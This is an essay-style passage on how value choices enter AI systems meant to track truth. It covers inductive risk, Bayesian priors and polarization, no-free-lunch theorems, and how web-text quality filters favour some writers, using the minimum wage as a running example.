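# Hidden value choices in AI systems built to track truth

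## How a value choice can enter a system built to find truth

Companies train and test AI systems to answer factual questions accurately, but that goal does not determine which text a system should learn from, whose opinion of its answers should count, or how much worse a false statement is than a missing one. Builders have to decide these things, and some of their decisions are value choices, meaning design decisions that the evidence does not settle and on which competent builders with different values could reasonably differ. A value choice can bring a worldview into the system's answers. A worldview is a connected set of moral, political, religious or cultural commitments that affects what a person finds plausible or important. A value choice is hidden when the user, and often the builder, cannot see it in the finished product.

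Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. The chatbot answers that moderate rises have had little effect on employment and that economists disagree about large ones. That may well be right, but people had already made many decisions that could affect the answer. They had collected the text the system learned from, including some mixture of economics journals, newspapers, trade union pages and forum posts, and had set up a filter to remove low-quality pages. Contractors had written model answers in the tone a guideline prescribed. Other contractors had compared draft answers and picked the better one, some preferring a hedged answer and others a plain yes or no. Whoever compiled the test questions had marked "minimum wage rises cause unemployment" as true or false, or had left it out as too disputed. The test's scoring either penalized a wrong answer more than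 an "I don't know" or treated the two alike. "Jobs" also had to be defined, whether as people in work, hours worked, or vacancies that employers never advertised.

### From training text to answer

The system behind a chatbot is a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its builders collect training text such as web pages, books, articles and computer code, and thin it out with a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents to include. At each position in the remaining text, an automatic procedure compares the program's prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that this token would get a higher probability next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, the builders have a base model, which only continues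 text. Given a question about wages, it may continue with four more questions, as on an exam paper, or with an angry shopkeeper's reply, because the training text contained both. The procedure rewards likeness to the training text rather than truth as such, so the base model is truthful only where truth made the text easier to predict.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The builders first train it on example answers. Then raters, who may be people or other models, judge which of several answers to the same question is best. The builders train a reward model on those judgements to score new answers roughly as the raters would, and they adjust the language model until its answers score well. Where a question has a checkable answer, they can also train on truth labels, which mark statements in a dataset as "true" or "false". Testing is nominally the last step, but builders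 use tests to compare candidate versions and tend to release the one that does best, so whoever writes the tests also influences the product.

Some builders deliberately train values into a model during post-training. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) examined such models and found that even values that sound positive or neutral could have side effects, such as making a model less safe or more anthropomorphic. The values a builder reports training into a model are therefore not a reliable guide to how it behaves.

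Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argued that designing a program to predict how likely a convicted person is to offend again requires a series of trade-offs that reflect values, making the program value-laden in much the way human decisions are. The first trade-offs concern the program's purpose, and the next concern its data. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, illustrates Biddle's point about data with research on racial bias in US police stops. The archives recorded each person's race as the officer had perceived it. The researchers thought this introduced errors, and suggested asking the person stopped or having a third party judge from the driver's licence photo. Each method gives a different "ground truth", and choosing between them requires a view of what race is.

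Biddle also identifies fairness as a stage where value choices enter. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot make its "high risk" label equally reliable for both groups and also have the same false alarm and miss rates across groups, so the designers have to choose which of these to give up. They also have to decide who can inspect the program and how much of it they can see.

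Applied to chatbots, Biddle's map gives four places where a value choice can enter: purpose, data and labels, the balance of errors, and disclosure. The map also needs to include raters, because chatbots are trained on their approval, while a recidivism program learns from official records. A judge uses a recidivism score for a known decision, but a chatbot's builders cannot foresee who will read an answer about the minimum wage or what the reader will do next.

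### Evidence and the cost of error

A builder might hope to confine values to outer decisions, such as the product's purpose, and let evidence alone determine what the system treats as true. Philosophers of science call this the value-free ideal. *Inductive risk* (Dressel, 2022) says that scientists should, as much as possible, avoid significant non-epistemic value judgements when making genuinely scientific choices. This rule doesn't cover the choice of topic or the use of the results. It also allows epistemic values, the qualities that people prize because they serve truth. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) gives simplicity and consistency with accepted theories as standard examples of epistemic values, and political and feminist values as standard examples of non-epistemic ones. It adds that the border is disputed, because some philosophers find political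 significance in supposedly epistemic values, and a commitment to feminism may serve truth by leading a scientist to uncover a sexist bias.

Dressel gives two reasons for wanting the ideal. The first is autonomy. If scientists' moral views shape their findings, those views narrow the options of everyone who relies on the findings, without their consent. The second is that wanting something to be true is not evidence that it is. Both reasons apply to chatbots with little adjustment. A voter who asks a chatbot about wages does not want the company's politics in the answer, especially without being told.

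The classic argument against the ideal of value-free science is Rudner's (1953) *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call this inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, given that the two mistakes have different consequences. Rudner was dissatisfied with the usual complaints about the ideal, for instance that scientists are only human or that they pick problems they care about, because a defender can dismiss these as failings or as things that happen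 before science begins.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted the inference but argued that if accepting hypotheses takes value judgements, scientists should stop accepting them and report probabilities, leaving the decision to whoever has to act. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus may be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a physician to inoculate a child. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe would fail one of them, but both can use the probability. This argument fits chatbots better than laboratories, because a chatbot gives the same answer about the minimum wage to a café owner, a student and a legislator's assistant. They stand to lose different things if the answer is wrong, so no one standard of "sure enough" suits them all.

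Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He wrote that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires weighing the possible mistakes. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and granted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that physics books list Maxwell's equations without giving their degree of confirmation. Later work has mostly strengthened Rudner's side. Hicks and colleagues point out that anyone who calculates a probability must first choose a model, settle what counts as evidence, decide how many possible sources of error to consider, and stop at some point. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes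 value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about gaps in Rudner's argument, then rebuilds the conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. A chatbot is in a similar position. It could say "70 per cent" instead of "probably", but the number would come from the same text, ratings and labels as the word.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument well beyond the final verdict, to choices made during research. Its main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats for two years and counted liver tumours. Pathologists have read the slides from the female rats at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The counts differed. The seven experts in 1990 could not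 agree even under a new classification system meant to add clarity, and settled the matter by majority vote.

Pathologists have to decide how to classify borderline slides of rat liver. Calling them all harmless reduces false alarms but makes dioxin look safer than it may be, and the public bears the risk. Calling them all cancerous protects the public but imposes costs on industry, possibly needlessly. The choice affected regulation, which the state of Maine relaxed after the 1990 reading. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, because their leanings would then affect treated and untreated rats alike, but here it could not fully work because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. Douglas finds the same problem in the choice of significance level, which comes before the slides are read, and in the later question of whether dioxin has a safe dose at all. Countries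 that assumed a safe threshold set permitted levels about 100 times higher than those that did not.

The slides are the most instructive part for AI because a pathologist sorting tissue into "tumour" and "no tumour" does much the same work as a contractor sorting statements into "true" and "false", and later users of the data see only the label. Sullivan draws a related lesson from two image classifiers built by roughly the same method, one to spot melanoma and one to infer sexual orientation from faces. The second needs much stronger evidence before anyone accepts its findings, given the weaker scientific support, the history of reading character from faces, and the harm a mistake would do to people who already face discrimination.

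Douglas also holds that values may affect how much evidence to demand but never count as evidence, so wanting X to be true is no reason to believe it. Non-epistemic values have no role where the chance of error is tiny or an error would affect nothing outside the research. Dressel goes further in defence of the ideal. He imagines a perfect scientist who gives weight T to scientific benefits and 1 − T to all others. T can be 1, in which case only scientific benefits count. Inductive risk therefore does not show that the perfect scientist must use non-epistemic values, though Dressel thinks it shows that he sometimes should. (A separate argument starts from the fact that the same data fit many generalisations. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some versions of it too quick but agrees that non-epistemic judgements enter in practice.) Dressel's weaker conclusion is enough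 for anyone examining a chatbot, because a builder who never thinks about the harm of errors still ends up with some standard of proof, and a builder with other values might have set a different one.

### A working test

A design decision is a hidden value choice if it meets all three of these conditions: the evidence leaves it open, reasonable people with different values would make it differently, and it changes the system's outputs.

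How much evidence a chatbot needs before it says flatly that minimum wage rises cost jobs is a value choice. Wage studies can help show whether jobs disappear, but they can't determine how much evidence a flat statement needs. A person who worries most about young people losing a first job will want the chatbot to give the warning on moderate evidence. Someone more worried about low pay will want stronger evidence before it tells millions of people that a rise does damage. The user reads "yes" if the standard of evidence is low and "the studies disagree" if it is high.

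A builder has no evidence about which random numbers to start training from, and two systems that differ only in those numbers can give somewhat different answers. But a socialist and a libertarian have no reason to prefer one set of numbers to another, so the choice doesn't meet the second condition. If the builder trains ten versions and keeps the one whose answers on wages they like best, however, that selection is a value choice.

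Mistakes do not meet the first condition. If a dataset dates the first US federal minimum wage to 1983 instead of 1938, the evidence shows the error, and builders would want to correct it whatever their politics. The melanoma classifier that Sullivan describes is accurate only on white skin because of its training data. That is a defect for anyone who wants to diagnose other patients, although the decision to release the program anyway may well be a value choice.

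A builder who knows what the evidence shows and trains the system to deny it is producing propaganda. This substitutes a wish for evidence, which Douglas rules out. A value choice doesn't require any intent to deceive, since two honest builders can set different standards of proof.

Unequal results are easy to misread. Suppose a fact-checking system marks more statements false from one party than from the other. If that party's politicians did say more false things, an accurate system will show the gap, and evening it out would make the system less accurate. But the gap may also come from which statements the builders chose to check or how they labeled disputed ones, and those decisions may reflect value choices. The size of the gap does not show which of these happened.

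## Priors and inductive biases

Drawing a conclusion from evidence requires a starting point. For someone who reasons in probabilities, this is a prior, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. For a learning algorithm, it is an inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that lead it to one generalisation over others that fit the same data ("bias" here implies no fault). If no starting point is neutral, values might have to enter a system even when its builders care only about truth. Some philosophers argue that they do, and the mathematics supports part of their case.

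### Bayes's rule and two readers of one report

Bayes's rule gives the probability a reasoner should assign to a claim after learning something new. It is simplest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, and 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For a claim H and evidence E, this means:

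P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose a town plans to raise its minimum wage. A café owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that rises of this size cost jobs, and a union organiser thinks there is a 5 per cent chance. Both read a report that cafés in a neighbouring town cut staff after a similar rise, and both think such a report is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The owner's odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91 per cent. The organiser's go from 1:19 to 10:19, or about 34 per cent. They still disagree about whether the claim is probably true, though neither has misread the report or miscalculated.

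Now let the organiser distrust the source. The report comes from an employers' association, and the organiser believes that the association puts out alarming reports mainly when it fears a rise will prove harmless. The organiser therefore thinks the report half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The same report now halves the organiser's odds, from 1:19 to 1:38, or about 2.6 per cent. (Someone who merely thought the association's reports worthless would use a ratio of 1 and stay at 5 per cent.) If more reports of the same kind arrive, each independent of the last, the probabilities develop like this:

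| Reports read | Owner | Organiser, if trusting the source | Organiser, if distrusting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 91% | 34% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 99% | 84% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% | 0.7% |

Three reports nearly erase the initial disagreement if the two trust the source equally, but widen it if they don't. A worldview can therefore affect a system's answers through how much the system trusts different sources, even if the system starts with no opinion about wages. How much to trust an employers' association is largely a factual question that the association's past record could help settle. When that record is thin, a person may rely on their politics instead.

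Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that ideally rational people can behave as the organiser does, even if it looks stubborn. Shared evidence pushes two reasoners further apart in opposite directions exactly when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the one who thought the claim less likely and above 1 for the other. The gap in percentage points can also widen while both move in the same direction, as it does when the owner and the trusting organiser read their first report. Reasoners don't need extreme priors to move in opposite directions. In one of the paper's examples, two polling experts put a party's chance of winning an election at 42 and 58 per cent, then learn who won each party's primary. The first considers the party's nominee its weaker candidate and drops to 33 per cent. The second considers the same nominee the strongest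 in the race and rises to 67 per cent.

Psychologists have seen something similar in experiments. In 1979 Lord and colleagues showed people conflicting studies on whether the death penalty deters crime, and those who had disagreed before disagreed more strongly afterwards. Other psychologists thought that no sound way of handling evidence could produce this. The theorem shows that one can, but it doesn't show whether the people in the experiment reasoned well.

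### When opinions merge

Bayesians have long answered the complaint that priors make science subjective by arguing that enough shared evidence will swamp them. They rely on merging-of-opinion theorems, the best known of which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, two people who watch the same stream of data indefinitely will come to agree in their predictions of the rest of it if their priors meet a condition called absolute continuity. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, defines one prior as absolutely continuous with respect to another if it gives positive probability only to events that the other also gives positive probability. If this holds in both directions, neither person has ruled out anything the other thinks possible, and both can be certain that they will eventually agree.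 Zaffora Blando also assumes that the evidence is complete, meaning that it would eventually settle every question the two people can ask.

The café owner and the distrustful organiser don't meet these conditions. They have read only one report, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a finite amount of evidence. Even with an endless supply of reports, they might still disagree. Suppose the owner is sure that the association issues such a report in 50 per cent of months if the claim is true and in 5 per cent if it is false. The organiser is sure that the figures are 20 and 40 per cent. (These figures give the likelihood ratios of ten and one half.) Each has ruled out the rates that the other expects, so absolute continuity fails. If reports arrive in half of all months forever, the owner becomes certain that the claim is true. The organiser considers only 20 and 40 per cent possible, so 40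 fits better and he or she becomes certain that the claim is false.

If the organiser gave even a 1 per cent chance to the owner's view of the association, a long run of reports in half of all months would lead the organiser to accept that view, because no other view would fit. But suppose the organiser suspects instead that the association reports the reverse of the truth, with the owner's two rates swapped. Reports in half of all months would then fit equally well with an honest association if rises cost jobs, or a dishonest one if they don't. The evidence is no longer complete, because no number of reports can decide between these two possibilities. The owner and the organiser need a different kind of evidence, such as payroll records.

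*Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) extends the theorem to a form of updating for uncertain evidence, such as most news reports. Nielsen and Stewart relax absolute continuity slightly and find that a rational reasoner must then be certain of ending in either consensus or polarization, but may not know which.

### The search for a neutral prior

Builders could avoid the problem if there were a prior that assumed nothing. The oldest candidate comes from the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting prior depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the options are that a wage rise reduces employment or doesn't, indifference gives a reduction a probability of one half. If the options are that employment falls, rises or stays the same, it gives a reduction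 one third. After the ten-to-one report, those priors become 91 and 83 per cent.

A more careful list won't always help. In an example popularized by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory produces cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less? Spreading probability evenly over lengths gives one half. But the same cubes have faces with areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and spreading probability evenly over areas gives one quarter. Their volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres, and spreading it evenly over volumes gives one eighth.

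Zaffora Blando notes that some "objective" Bayesians hope to use symmetry to identify the right priors. This works well for dice because we know that relabelling the faces doesn't change how a die falls, but nobody has comparable knowledge about labour markets. Sterkenburg reports general agreement that any choice of prior expresses restrictive assumptions.

Another candidate prior favours simple explanations. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed considering every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −L, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. To predict what comes next, one adds up the weights of the programs that predict each outcome. This prior looks neutral because it covers every pattern a computer could generate.

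But the length of a program depends on the programming language. A theory that takes one short command in one language may need 100 extra bits in a language without that command, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 10^30. Defenders correctly reply that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so changing languages adds at most that length to any program, and enough data will outweigh the difference. On a question with only a few dozen studies, however, the translator's length may matter more than all the evidence. Anyone can also design a language in which their favourite theory is the shortest. Sterkenburg mentions a similar limit in the work of Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought that evidence supports hypotheses to an objective degree, but that this degree depends on which logical language is used, a choice he considered pragmatic.

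These choices need not be value choices. People of different politics have no reason to disagree about whether to measure length in Python or C. But they might well disagree about a language with "market wage" as a basic term that required a long definition for "bargaining power", because it would make some theories of wages look simpler than others.

### The model class

Most machine learning systems do not start from an explicit prior. In supervised classification, an algorithm receives examples with correct labels and has to find a rule for labelling new cases. The most basic method is empirical risk minimisation. The designer specifies a model class, a set of candidate rules, and the algorithm picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. For a rule h and n examples, the training error is:

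training error of h = (number of examples that h labels wrongly) / n

The designer really wants a low true risk, the probability that h mislabels a fresh case. Nobody can measure this directly, but learning theory links the two quantities. Suppose the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source and the model class is not so flexible that it can fit almost any set of labels. Then, as Sterkenburg explains, a large enough training set makes it very likely that the chosen rule's true risk is close to the lowest in the class. The chosen rule will still be poor if every rule in the class is poor.

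A breakfast example in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) can show how much an algorithm's predictions depend on its model class. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose someone has tried every kind except the two that are both hot and bright, and found none of the six tasty. One designer's model class contains rules on which a single feature decides the taste, plus the rules "all tasty" and "none tasty". Only "none tasty" fits the six results, so the algorithm predicts that the untried bowls will be bad. Another designer assumes that a bowl is tasty exactly when two particular features occur together. The only rule of this kind that fits is "hot and bright", so the algorithm predicts that both untried bowls will be good. Both rules fit the same data with zero training error.

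Today's neural networks are flexible enough that the classical guarantee should fail, yet they often do well on new cases, and theorists do not fully understand why. Their inductive bias seems to come from both the training procedure and the network's structure. In a chatbot, the base model acts somewhat like a prior for post-training, since it largely determines which answers are likely at the start.

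### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, rule out an algorithm that works well on every problem. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's simplest illustration, someone predicts on three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method, including "always say tasty" and "say the opposite of yesterday", makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, each method is therefore wrong half the time.

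Wolpert's theorem shows that every classification algorithm has an expected error of one half on cases outside its training data, averaged over all possible problems with two labels. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers usually choose between methods by testing them on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best (cross-validation). On Wolpert's reading, keeping the one that does worst has just as much formal justification.

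The dispute is about the average, which gives every possible problem the same weight. Under this weighting, a bad breakfast is as likely as a tasty one even after a thousand tasty breakfasts, so experience is never informative. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this describes a completely random universe where learning is impossible. Unsurprisingly, all algorithms do equally badly there. The equal weights are another case of indifference, and they also depend on how one divides the possibilities. If "bad" is split into "bland" and "burnt", a random guess is right one third of the time instead of half.

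Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that the result doesn't depend on this one weighting, because for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many priors that favour one as favour the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had already rejected this kind of argument, because counting all priors equally makes the disputed assumption again, this time about priors. They also see no reason to believe that nature draws learning problems from any probability distribution.

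Even people who want a flat prior disagree about which one. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz prefers to spread probability evenly over frequencies (how often breakfast is tasty) instead of over exact sequences of tasty and not-tasty days. After three tasty breakfasts, his prior makes the probability of a fourth 80 per cent, while equal weights on sequences leave it at 50. Wolpert objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict Schurz's prior.

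A weaker theorem, which involves no averaging, is that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In a textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, the algorithm sees at most half of the possible cases. There is then always a problem on which its expected error exceeds one quarter, although another algorithm makes no errors. This is enough to show that every such algorithm has an inductive bias. It also counts against the idea that machine learning draws conclusions from data without any theory. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, attributes that idea to an untenable picture of scientific objectivity.

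The weaker theorem doesn't make all methods equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies for the problem, so one can judge the method relative to that model. Learning theory can prove that, given a suitable model class, picking the rule with the fewest training errors is better than picking the one with the most. The builder then has to defend the particular assumptions in the model class, which is easier than proving that the whole universe is suited to learning.

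### Must the assumptions be values?

The need for assumptions does not by itself show that any of them are moral or political. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could not keep values out of algorithms. A defender of the value-free ideal would tell this engineer to rely only on epistemic values such as simplicity and consistency. Johnson doubts that anyone can separate these from other values, and gives two arguments based on the work of the philosopher Helen Longino.

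The argument from justification concerns an engineer's reasons for preferring one list of values to another. The standard list includes consistency with accepted theories. Longino contrasts this with novelty, which some feminists prize because accepted theories have helped to hide women's oppression. Their reason is political, but choosing consistency protects those same theories, so Johnson considers that choice political too. An engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one also has to say why, and the reason will probably involve what the program is for and where people will use it.

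Johnson also argues that a value like simplicity is shaped by the politics of its surroundings. US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992, with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average differences in how they metabolise it. Twenty years later, research showed that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Johnson thinks a preference for simplicity lay behind the assumption that the male body was typical, and that a social hierarchy had shaped this preference.

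The Ambien case is a strong example of harm, but it contains both an error and a value choice. The dose for women was wrong, and when evidence eventually showed this, anyone who cared only about truth had reason to give up the simple assumption that men and women needed the same dose. The value choice was how much checking to require before approval. Someone who most wanted new drugs quickly might accept less checking than someone who most feared injuries to women. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects to calling epistemic criteria "values" at all, because they are means of getting closer to the truth.

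Johnson also considers Jeffrey's proposal to report only probabilities. A computer might come closer than any scientist to an ideal Bayesian, so the argument from inductive risk might not apply to its reports. Johnson replies that most programs go on to classify people or make decisions, and that the methods behind the probabilities may still involve values. An ideal Bayesian would also still need a prior.

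Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, looks for an argument for the role of non-epistemic values in theory choice that applies to every subject and does not depend on human weakness. The argument starts from the no free lunch theorem. If all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, we cannot use accuracy to choose between them. Simplicity and the other epistemic values then need a justification that doesn't rest on accuracy, and it is hard to find one that is purely epistemic. Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values are the natural way to supply that justification.

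Sterkenburg thinks both arguments reach their conclusions too quickly. Dotan's claim about equal accuracy depends on Wolpert's disputed average. The weaker theorem still shows that assumptions are necessary, but they can be ordinary beliefs about the subject. Suppose a chemist finds that one sample of a salt forms crystals of a certain shape. If the chemist already believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic shape, a single sample is enough to conclude that all samples of the salt probably have the same shape. The chemist holds this belief because it seems true of crystals, and although it could be wrong, it is no more political than the measurement of the sample.

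Someone can always ask what justifies the belief about crystals, and then what justifies that justification, perhaps without ever reaching a final answer. But Sterkenburg points out that moral and political values could not supply a final answer either. If they could, they would solve the problem of induction. Johnson suggests that people have to stop asking at some point and that stopping is a practical decision. Sterkenburg calls this suggestion natural but says it presupposes that designers must make such a decision.

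Johnson's argument from social context is also harder to apply to very general rules. Theorists argued for Bayes's rule and empirical risk minimisation without any particular application in mind, and an engineer working on bail decisions or chatbots can rely on those arguments. Sterkenburg doesn't conclude from this that machine learning is value-free, and accepts that non-epistemic choices enter in practice. In *For Values in Science*, Brown reports a near consensus against the value-free ideal among philosophers who work on science and values.

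### Reading zip codes

Sterkenburg shows this with an early neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It labelled greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels from 0 to 9. The designers gave it a convolutional structure, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image instead of learning separate ones for each part. This is a strong inductive bias. It left the network with fewer numbers to learn and excluded many rules that would make no sense for shapes. The reasons for it are facts about images: a detector that finds a stroke in one corner is likely to be useful in another, and a 7 remains a 7 if it moves slightly to the left.

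The designers had weaker reasons for other decisions. The training procedure could only approximate the rule with the fewest errors, and it could not work with a simple count of mistakes, so they used a smoother measure of error (a choice that can matter a great deal in other systems). They also had to choose a mathematical function for the network's units and a range for its random starting values. None of these choices followed from what they knew about digits, and they made them partly for convenience. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical considerations belong with ethical and social values. Such design decisions are rarely hidden value choices, since people's politics give them no reason to prefer one mathematical function to another.

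The training images came from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and LeCun and colleagues reported failures on writing styles missing from the training set. Someone who learned to write abroad may put a bar through a 7 or a long upstroke on a 1. If the network has seen few such digits, it may misread them more often, and that person's letters will go astray more often than their neighbours' do. Everyone would agree that these misreadings are errors. But if the post office can collect only a limited number of new samples, it has to choose between common styles, which would prevent the most errors overall, and rare ones, which would spread the errors more evenly. This is a value choice, as is the decision to replace the people who used to read the zip codes.

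A language model's structure also contains assumptions, such as how earlier words can help predict later ones. It is hard to see how these would favour the café owner over the union organiser. Assumptions about wages, or about how far to trust an employers' association, are much more likely to come from the model's training text.

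## Filters that decide which text a model learns from

Most training text comes from the web, and builders throw most of the web away. Common Crawl, the public archive many of them start from, held around 250 billion pages in 2023. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran a standard set of filters on a sample of it. Simple rules left 13 per cent of the text, and removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier then left 2.1 per cent of the original text. Much of the loss was text in other languages, since an English-only rule alone would have left 28 per cent. Few people of any politics would object to removing the many privacy policies, stray bits of code and pornographic pages in Common Crawl, but builders who keep only a fiftieth of the text also have to choose between pages that some people would want to keep.

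### How a quality filter works

Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, describe every filter as a way of giving each document a value plus a rule for acting on that value. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the steps for the popular kind that uses a classifier:

1. The builders choose a small set of reference texts that they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or books.
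2. They train a classifier to tell these texts from ordinary web pages.
3. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the page is to be one of the reference texts.
4. The builders set a cut-off and keep the pages that score above it.

Nobody tells the classifier which pages are true or well argued. If it does its job perfectly, and has seen equal numbers of reference texts and web pages, the score of a page is:

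score = P(page | reference texts) / [P(page | reference texts) + P(page | ordinary web)]

Suppose pages like a journal abstract on the minimum wage are eight times as common among the reference texts as on the ordinary web. The abstract scores 8/9, or 0.89. Pages like a union leaflet that opens with "You can't live on this" are four times as common on the ordinary web as among the reference texts, so the leaflet scores 1/5, or 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model trains on the abstract but not the leaflet. Suppose the builders then add union and trade-association newsletters to the reference texts, making pages like the leaflet twice as common there as on the web. The leaflet's score rises to 0.67 and the model trains on it too, although its wording and accuracy have not changed.

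Choosing the reference texts is therefore a value choice whenever people with different values would include different kinds of writing. The scoring itself is mechanical, but setting the cut-off is also a value choice. A strict cut-off loses sound pages and a lax one lets in junk, so builders must choose which way to err, as Douglas's pathologists did with borderline slides. Some builders, including GPT-3's, use the score to set a page's chance of inclusion instead of applying a fixed cut-off, which makes this choice less sharp but doesn't remove it.

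### Rules, perplexity and language detection

Builders usually combine classifiers with other filters, which go wrong in different ways.

| Filter | What it measures | What it may wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Likeness to the reference texts, compared with the ordinary web | Sound writing in an unfamiliar style or on an unfamiliar subject |
| Rules | Length, repetition, symbols, common words, banned words | Technical pages, and dialects in which banned words are ordinary |
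| Perplexity | How badly a small language model, often trained on Wikipedia, predicts the text | Dialects and informal writing |
| Language identification | How likely the page is to be in the wanted language | Bilingual pages and pages full of foreign names |

Even rules, which look the most neutral because anyone can read them, can involve value choices. One common rule drops any page that contains fewer than two words from a list of eight, such as "the" and "with". According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection found that a standard set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the mathematics, code and science text it had selected for its model. Reflection wanted that text, so it corrected the error by filtering technical pages separately. A list of banned words is harder to correct. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the list behind C4, a widely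 used training set, disproportionately removes African American Language. Someone whose priority is keeping out obscenity will accept that loss more readily than someone who wants the model to understand the dialect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that language identification and perplexity filters effectively remove minority dialects and languages with little written text.

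### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan, Card and colleagues' *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) is the founding study of whose writing these filters remove. They used OpenAI's description to rebuild the filter for GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. The reference texts were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The replica could tell these from ordinary web pages about 92 per cent of the time.

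To compare writers from different places within one genre, the researchers collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matched them to official data on each school and its area. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from places that were more urban, wealthier and better educated. Each effect was modest. The average score rose by one point with a doubling of local house prices, or with an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. But the effects add up. The study's figures imply that articles from a school in a wholly urban county would score about 11 points higher than those from a school in a wholly rural county, if the urban area also had homes worth four times as much and 60 per cent of adults with degrees instead of 20.

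Subject matter affected scores much more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher, but that simple correlation can't separate the effect of politics from those of city life and education. The schools all used the same website template, so they were not a random sample.

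Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality, since newspapers with more money behind them might score higher simply because they are better. They found no significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. With samples that large, a sizeable difference would very probably have shown up. Scores for English-language exam essays correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored below non-fiction and novels, and even below amateur fan fiction. Prize juries and examiners have their own tastes, as the researchers say, so a mismatch with them proves little. The filter's failure to favour reliable news outlets is a more serious problem for a system built to track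 truth, which would clearly benefit from such a preference.

### Whose pages disappear

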